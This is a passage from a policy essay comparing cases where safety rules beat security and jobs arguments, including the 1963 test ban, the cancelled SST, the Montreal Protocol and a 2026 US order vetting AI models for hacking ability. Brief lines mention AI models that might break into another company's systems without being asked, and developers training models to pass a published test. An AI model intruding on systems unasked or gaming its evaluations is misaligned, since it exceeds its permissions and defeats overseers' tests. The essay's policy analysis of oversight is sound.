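The evidence about the public is fairly good for the United States, though it concerns rivalry and speed more than jobs. The evidence about officials is much weaker, because none of these studies randomly assigned legislators or regulators to hear the argument and then measured what they did. Officials may also ignore a majority simply because few people base their vote on AI. Jones reports that the Human Artistry Campaign called AI a "vote-moving issue", but the campaign would benefit if politicians believed that.

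Because most voters care about American leadership, politicians can also cite China as a pretext for rejecting a rule they oppose for other reasons, even when those voters would have preferred the rule.

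## When has safety prevailed over the security argument?

Safety has prevailed over the security argument when supporters of safety could present the danger as a threat to the country and the rule let the country's strategic programme continue. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where tests spread radioactive fallout, but they continued testing underground. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for the government to examine AI models with advanced hacking abilities before their release, twelve days after he called off the signing of a similar draft. Companies take part voluntarily, and specialists disagree about whether the order was a gain for safety. In both cases, military or intelligence officials got something in return.

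### Fallout in milk and baby teeth

A nuclear explosion near the ground creates fallout by pulling up soil and debris, mixing them with radioactive material and throwing them high into the air. The heavy particles come down within hours, while the finest can drift around the world for months before rain washes them out.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958. The most notorious was Bravo, an American test in the Pacific in 1954. It exploded with the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, nearly twice what its designers had expected, and contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of its crew.

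People far from any test were also exposed to fallout, largely through milk. Strontium-90, a substance in fallout, settles on grass that cows eat and passes into their milk. The body absorbs it like calcium, so it builds up in the bones and teeth of children who drink the milk, and it takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. From the late 1950s, the US Public Health Service measured the radioactivity of milk from around the country.

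Milk samples showed how much strontium-90 children were swallowing but not how much stayed in their bodies. Researchers could not take bone from healthy children, so in 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's lost baby teeth. Much of a baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year of life, so a tooth lost in 1960 could show how much strontium-90 a child had absorbed in about 1953. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss published the first results, which showed that the amount had risen among children born in the early 1950s.

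These measurements proved that people had been exposed to fallout, but not that it had made them ill. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) denied that testing harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Scientists still argue about the effects of low doses. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

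### Would stopping the tests surrender the American lead?

Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman who had supported the Detroit reactor, agreed with senior Pentagon officials that the United States had to keep testing nuclear weapons to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, still argued that the country could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments".

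Some of President Eisenhower's scientific advisers saw the American lead in nuclear weapons as a reason to seek limits on testing. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that the United States could expect to be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon by the end of the year, and that it would keep important technical advantages if it and the Soviet Union then stopped testing. In September 2026, by contrast, Trump gave the American lead in AI as his reason for not seeking limits with China.

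A test ban would protect that lead only if the Soviet Union obeyed it. Instruments can detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country could also muffle an underground explosion. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled a less plausible warning from the military that the Soviets might test weapons behind the moon.

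American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. For years they asked for 20 visits annually, enough to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors there. They later lowered their request to between eight and ten, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

If there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random, 20 visits would give them a 20 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and about a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one site in a series of ten tests. With three visits, the chances would fall to 3 per cent and 27 per cent. Three visits might still have deterred a cautious government, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that nobody could cheat.

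Khrushchev called the inspectors spies, and he later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The three countries stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

### How Kennedy won the Senate

Negotiators got around the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The United States had suggested this several times since 1959. Khrushchev accepted it in July 1963, and the three governments agreed on a text within two weeks and signed it on 5 August.

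The treaty's stated aims included ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). When Kennedy presented it to Americans, he named the end of fallout as just one of four benefits, along with lower international tension, fewer new nuclear powers and stronger American security. He admitted that the treaty carried risks but called it "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race".

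Kennedy was especially afraid that nuclear weapons would spread. He had warned in March that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he hoped a ban would isolate China, which was close to building its own. McNamara told other officials that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. This was a more direct answer to the chiefs than an appeal to children's health, because it weighed one national security risk against another.

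The chiefs could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. They grudgingly supported it in exchange for a promise of aggressive underground testing, more money for the weapons laboratories and better ways of detecting Soviet tests. Teller continued to oppose it. In the floor debate, recorded in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator who favoured the treaty said that every witness but one had told the committee the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. He dismissed the exception, saying "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller". The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

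Kennedy's security case was only one reason for this result. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and years of campaigning against fallout had made a ban popular. Alarm about fallout probably created the demand for a treaty, and the bargain with the chiefs made it safe for doubtful senators to vote for one.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did much less to restrain the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for almost three decades, and EBSCO notes that underground testing increased. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the part of the arms race that people could see and most disliked.

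### From Claude Mythos to the June order

Anthropic disclosed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos in April 2026, which gave even officials with little interest in AI safety a reason to worry about banks and government networks. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put beating China ahead of guardrails.

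CSIS attributes Trump's decision to call off the signing on 21 May partly to opposition from technology executives. The online essay *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says that Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported.

The signed order was nearly the same as a leaked draft. Both made the review voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing. The main difference was that the signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump administration, was surprised that Trump had changed so little after criticising the draft so strongly. The argument about China therefore seems to have shortened the review and delayed the order by twelve days, but not to have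 stopped the order.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a process with four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
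3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Trump still made the growth and security arguments in the order. The order opens by crediting the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the country ahead in AI.

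### What has happened since

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. The department told the company it needed an export licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took the models down.

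Two weeks later, the department let approved organisations use Mythos again, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. It lifted the remaining controls the following week, after Anthropic agreed to actively look for and fix security risks, according to DW.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider launch came on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that officials were also pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

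The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The framework is not classified, although the tests and thresholds are (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Only participating companies get the details, so other developers and American allies have to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

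### Was the order a gain for safety?

CSIS doubts that the order changed much in practice. The leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, and the order mostly extended this access to more agencies. On this view, those who wanted to put speed first had won.

Ball described the order as a fairly major win for the officials who worried about safety, but also as a mistake, because it prepared the ground for compulsory licensing. He asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Part of the answer is that the order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and a month's warning would help that work even if nobody changed the model.

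*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the best case that the order was a gain. It argues that any mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous, and that the order starts to build one.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the review became compulsory in practice once other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. He thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that a president could use it to punish a company he disliked. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic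 at the time. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the export controls and that no such review was required.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS was writing about the order's text and Conner mainly about what the administration did next. The text required little. The government's real power came from export controls, which could take a product off the market overnight. Together, the order and the controls probably improved safety against hacking, since officials twice held back a powerful model while they considered its risks. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety improved, because the administration has not published its testers' findings.

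### Why safety won in these cases

Supporters of both the test ban and the vetting order presented the danger as a threat to the nation and accepted a rule that left the strategic programme intact. An official who cares mostly about national security will rate the harm *H* as greater if it includes new nuclear powers or attacks on banks. The cost *C* is lower if the laboratories can continue testing underground, or if an AI company can train its next model during the review.

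Safety lost in the dispute over the Detroit reactor, where neither condition held. An accident would have harmed people around Detroit and Toledo but would not have helped the Soviet Union. The commissioners could act on the advisers' doubts only by delaying a reactor they considered very important to the nuclear programme.

A later vote helps to separate the two conditions. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Its supporters also made a security argument, that it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

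| Case | Danger presented as a threat to the nation? | Strategic programme left intact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit reactor permit, 1956 | No | No, in the commissioners' view | Safety lost |
| Ban on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, along with the danger to health | Yes | Safety won |
| Ban on all tests, 1999 vote | Yes | No | Safety lost |
| AI vetting order, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Safety won, in a weak form |

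Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in other ways. Fallout was real and measurable, but an accident near Detroit was only a possibility. Appointed commissioners decided on the reactor permit, while senators had to answer to voters who wanted the tests to stop. Opponents of the complete ban also said nobody could verify it. Still, the comparison suggests that security language alone is not enough when a rule would end something the military wants to keep.

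### The costs of arguing in security terms

Secrecy is one drawback, and it can make policy worse as well as less democratic. In late 1958 Air Force analysts concluded that underground tests would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts in Geneva had thought, so American negotiators took a harder line on inspections. But the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years. The talks had other problems, so the mistake may not have prevented a complete ban, but it made one look harder to verify than it was.

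The vetting order carries a similar risk. Ball noted that most AI company employees have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. Outsiders may also learn less from CAISI, a civilian body that has published useful comparisons of American and Chinese models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing reports on advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

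Security agencies also gain control when they define the danger themselves. The NSA's director decides which AI models the order covers, and in August his deputy said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw secret and use it. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supports the order, worries that customers in Europe and elsewhere will trust American models less if a spy agency has handled them first. If he is right, American companies could lose sales because of a review that officials justified by appealing to American leadership.

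A rule written for a security threat can also miss other kinds of harm. The June order measures only how well a model can hack, not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether its developer can control it. A test of hacking ability might have shown that OpenAI's models could break into Hugging Face's systems, but not that they would do so without being asked. The order also does not address lost jobs or models that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

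Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Hammond suggests putting CAISI in charge and having the NSA supply the test questions, which would be kept secret because developers could train their models to pass a published test. The government could then publish the results without revealing the questions. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, provided he discloses the decision and the company can challenge it in court.

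## When has safety prevailed over the jobs argument?

The jobs argument can fail even when the jobs are real. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner while 17,000 people were working on it and the aerospace industry was in a deep slump. Public anger about noise had made the project a national issue, and doubts about its cost made it hard to defend. In 1987 the United States signed a treaty to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The largest manufacturer of these chemicals had once warned that 200,000 American jobs depended on them, but by 1987 it wanted a treaty that would also bind its foreign competitors.

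### The race with Concorde

President John F. Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport (SST) in June 1963. Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner Britain and France were developing, and the Soviet Union was working on its own, the Tu-144. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) says officials feared that foreign domination of the market would damage American prestige, exports and one of the country's strongest industries. Yet the institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had found "no economic justification for an SST program".

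An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by the sudden rise in air pressure. According to Kennedy's proposal, people would accept a rise of 1 pound per square foot, while a rise of 2.5 pounds would be comparable to an explosion or thunder at close range.

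In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested sonic booms on the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City. For five months, military aircraft made eight booms a day, with an average pressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. When the tests ended, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. If the poll was representative, about 80,000 people thought they could not. More than 15,000 complained, and the government paid $218,000 for broken glass and plaster.

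Boeing then gave up its first design because the movable wings were too heavy, and the FAA chose a replacement weighing 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. The pressure from its sonic booms would average 2 pounds per square foot in level flight and 3.5 while it accelerated.

The evidence about the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, was much weaker. In May 1970 Russell Train, President Nixon's chief environmental adviser, told Congress that water vapour from 500 supersonic aircraft might destroy some of the ozone. Magruder (1971), the head of the SST programme, answered that a study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had dismissed the danger. Scientists later thought that water vapour mattered less than Train had feared, but that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust might matter more.

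### Forecasts of lost jobs and exports

Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST) in 1969. A panel in the first review found that the threat from Concorde was not materialising, and the second, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport". His officials tried to keep both reviews secret.

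By early 1971 Magruder was warning that without the SST the American aerospace industry might not survive in its existing form, and that the country could import more civil aircraft than it exported. He told Congress that the prototypes would create at least 50,000 jobs. He got this figure by multiplying the 17,000 people already at work by about three, to include the jobs that their spending and their suppliers' spending would support.

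That calculation left out the jobs that the government's money would have supported if it had gone to other projects or stayed with taxpayers. The government had paid 79 per cent of the programme's costs. The Department of Transportation had sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state could expect, and the economist George Eads drew one showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

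Other economists doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Fifteen prominent economists, from the free-market Milton Friedman to the liberal John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against it. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, calculated that it would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747.

### How Congress voted

Congress had approved money for the SST by wide margins until the end of 1969. The majority then disappeared within about a year:

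| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 |

After the first Senate defeat, negotiators from the two chambers put the money back in the bill, but the Senate killed their version on 29 December 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Temporary spending measures kept the project going into 1971. In May 1971 the House briefly reversed itself again and backed the project. Nixon praised it for acting "on behalf of thousands of workers", but the Senate refused to follow. The jobs argument had failed even with some of labour's allies, including Senator Hubert Humphrey, who owed a great deal to the unions but voted against the aircraft in March, according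 to Time's *How the SST Died*.

Historians disagree about how much the noise mattered. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, calls sonic booms the key to the victory. According to HistoryNet, an online history magazine, the Senate mostly debated whether the aircraft made economic sense. Primack and von Hippel also think that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

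The timing supports Suisman's view, at least partly. Economists had doubted the project since 1963, but Congress had kept funding it. The public campaign was new. It began in 1967, when William Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator for Harvard and MIT, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran in his spare time. By 1970 candidates for Congress had to explain their votes on the SST. But the federal budget was also tighter by then, and the Vietnam War had made people more sceptical of official promises.

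Noise and cost were also hard to separate. Nixon's transportation secretary had promised that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. This would have spared most Americans the sonic booms, but it also ruled out many of the routes on which the FAA had expected airlines to use the aircraft. A smaller SST would have been quieter but carried too few passengers to make money.

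### What happened to the jobs and the rivals

The warning about jobs was partly right. Boeing laid off 7,500 people immediately after the project ended, according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington state. But the company lost about 60,000 jobs in the slump, and the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes Boeing's layoffs to a downturn in civil aviation. By Magruder's own figures, the industry had already cut its production workforce by 26 per cent in 1970, before the project ended.

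The foreign aircraft, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, did not take over the market. Airlines had held options on 74 Concordes, but only the British and French state airlines bought any, and the manufacturers built just 20. Concorde last carried paying passengers in October 2003. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the type's passenger service ended in 1978. The FAA's 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land reduced Concorde's prospects, but it would have restricted an American supersonic airliner too.

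Magruder was closer to the truth when he warned that Europe was preparing an aircraft for every part of the market. Airbus became Boeing's main competitor, but by selling ordinary jets.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) blamed "decades of stifling regulations" for the loss of American leadership. AIN (2025) reported that Representative Troy Nehls, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said the order would keep the country "competitive against our foreign adversaries". No foreign airline was flying a supersonic aircraft at the time.

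A year later the FAA proposed the first of two rules to replace the ban. According to the FAA's *Supersonic Flight*, the proposal would let aircraft exceed the speed of sound if they kept harmful booms from reaching the ground. The second rule would set noise limits for take-off, landing and supersonic flight, and the agency wants to finish both by mid-2027. If the limits are strict enough, people on the ground will keep most of the protection they have now. NASA is testing an aircraft designed to make a quiet thump instead of a boom, so the technical case for changing the rule is stronger than it was in 1973.

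### Warnings about the CFC industry

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and blow plastic into foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

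DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity, asked for two or three years to study the theory before the government acted. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a spokesman estimated that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Like the vinyl chloride forecast of the same period, these figures measured the size of the industries involved rather than what a rule would cost them, since a refrigerator maker, for example, could change the gas it used without closing.

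Shoppers and retailers acted against CFC sprays before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large brands followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and a dozen states considered bills. Federal agencies announced a national phase-out in 1977. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported estimates that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million. The ban began in 1978 and covered most aerosols by April 1979.

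Other governments did less, and the competitiveness argument proved partly right. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban. Some of this loss probably came from lower sales at home rather than from customers switching to foreign companies, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies sold mostly near their own factories. For example, if American companies made 50 of every 100 tons of CFCs and a ban at home cut their sales by 20 tons, their share would fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent even if foreign companies sold nothing extra. Still, the American companies had idle plants and could not raise their prices for more than a decade.

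In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs to other uses, and DuPont helped organise manufacturers and their customers against it. The plan stalled because scientists cut their forecast of ozone loss from around 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the public thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

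### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it, but the discovery revived public alarm. The following year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing production of CFCs would eventually deplete the ozone layer, and in September 1986 the company publicly endorsed international limits.

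The position of American companies at home explains much of the change. They had already lost the aerosol market, and they expected stricter rules whether or not other countries acted. The State Department feared that if the treaty talks failed, courts would force the EPA to impose cuts on American companies alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers. Companies had opposed American rules because they worried about competitiveness, but once they thought such rules were unavoidable, the same worry led them to want equal limits on Europeans. DuPont supported the treaty on the understanding that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

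DuPont also expected to profit from the substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, while the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and few companies could make them. Most customers could afford the difference. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18. But DuPont could sell the substitutes in large quantities only if governments everywhere restricted CFCs, which were cheaper.

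DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. Calculations by the company's own scientists did influence them, but strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole came only in late 1987, a year after the company changed its policy. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators in a letter, quoted in the Greenpeace paper *Du Pont*, that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

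### A hundred to one

Reagan's cabinet was divided over the treaty in early 1987. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led officials who questioned the science and feared harm to the economy, while Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA wanted large cuts. In May the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, compared the costs with the benefits.

*Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) reported that an international freeze on CFCs, followed by a 20 per cent cut, would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The council valued this at $1,328 billion, or roughly $1.3 million a life. The cost would be at most $13 billion, so the benefits would be about 100 times as large. A further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, but the benefits would exceed the cost by a much smaller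 margin.

These figures were uncertain because the council assumed that people would not respond to stronger sunlight by covering up, and because it relied on forecasts extending far into the next century. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that the choice to treat future generations as equal to the present one was essential to the analysis. But the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by enough to allow for large errors. If the benefits had been a tenth as large and the costs five times as high, the first step would still have been worth twice what it cost.

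The study reversed the usual imbalance, in which the cost of a rule is quantified and the harm it would prevent is not. It was also hard to dismiss as propaganda, since it came from the president's own economists. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers, but by 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The study was probably one of several causes, since the chief American negotiator gave most of the credit to Shultz, and the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives.

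### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty had two features that answered the competitiveness argument. It would take effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so no government had to act while most of its rivals remained free. It also limited trade with countries that stayed out:

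- Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect.
- They would later stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.
- From 1993, a rich member's exports to non-members would count towards its own limit.

A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans by showing that it obeyed the same limits. North America, Europe and Japan used about 80 per cent of the controlled chemicals, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, so these rules made it unattractive to stay out and sell CFCs to the rest of the world. In terms of the payoff table for the United States and China, the trade limits made cheating less rewarding than complying. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them change over. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

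Industry's worries did weaken the treaty. The EPA had wanted to end production within about a decade, and DuPont preferred the treaty's compromise to the stricter rules it expected at home. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out only in 1990, when the evidence was stronger and DuPont had already committed to one.

DuPont also repeated the old warnings in January 1990, when it testified that moving the deadline up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. The next year its executives urged the EPA to speed up, and President George H. W. Bush set a deadline of the end of 1995. By then DuPont had lost some of its most profitable customers, because many electronics companies were cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or had found ways to avoid cleaning them.

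In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman disagrees with the usual praise for the Montreal Protocol. He argues that its costs were substantial and that the threat was much less serious than people had said. Owners of older refrigerators and air conditioners did have to pay for scarcer refrigerant or new equipment. But the EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, so the costs would have to be enormous to outweigh that benefit.

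### What defeated the jobs argument?

Doubtful forecasts helped safety prevail in both cases, but they have not always been enough. The fear of losing a nuclear power race in the 1950s also rested on weak evidence, yet the Atomic Energy Commission approved the reactor near Detroit. A forecast seems easier to dismiss when people can point to a substitute. Chipmakers gave up the solvents linked to miscarriages, for which they had substitutes, but they have won exemptions for PFAS, which are harder to replace.

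The SST depended on public money, so its opponents only had to persuade one chamber of Congress not to fund it, rather than pass a rule over industry's objections. Safety advocates used similar leverage in 1957, when the nuclear industry needed a limit on its liability, and in 1992, when the chip consortium Sematech needed its subsidy renewed. They had much less leverage once Congress had committed the money, as it had for new chip plants by 2024.

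Rules that also bind competitors address the competitiveness argument most directly. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed limits on hot water from nuclear plants as long as coal and oil plants were exempt, and Congress then passed a law that covered most plants of both kinds. The chip industry shows what can happen without such a rule. American factories stopped using the dangerous solvents in the 1990s, but their promise to do so did not cover the Korean factories that were supplying a growing share of American companies' chips.

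AI meets the condition about public money least well. The largest American AI companies pay for their own data centres, so Congress cannot stop them by refusing to fund them. Governments still have some leverage through military contracts, tax breaks and permits for data centres, but AI companies depend on these much less than Boeing depended on money from Congress for the SST.

The forecasts about AI are open to doubt, because complying with current safety laws seems cheap for large developers and a short review would not necessarily make the United States lose its lead. But supporters of stricter rules have no equivalent of the 1987 study, which estimated how many cancers a given loss of ozone would cause. Nobody can calculate how many deaths a safety test for frontier models would prevent.

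AI rules bind competitors only in part. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover foreign companies that do business there, but no treaty limits what Chinese and American developers do at home. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a coordinated slowdown, which resembles DuPont's change of position. But DuPont expected strict rules at home and had a more profitable product to sell once they came. American AI companies face only small fines under state laws, which the president wants to override. They would have a stronger commercial reason to seek a treaty if they expected Congress to bind them first.

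The trade limits on CFCs would also be harder to copy for AI. Countries in an agreement could deny advanced chips or market access to developers outside it. But China has a huge market of its own and makes a growing share of its own AI chips, so it would lose less by staying out than a maker of CFCs would have in 1987.
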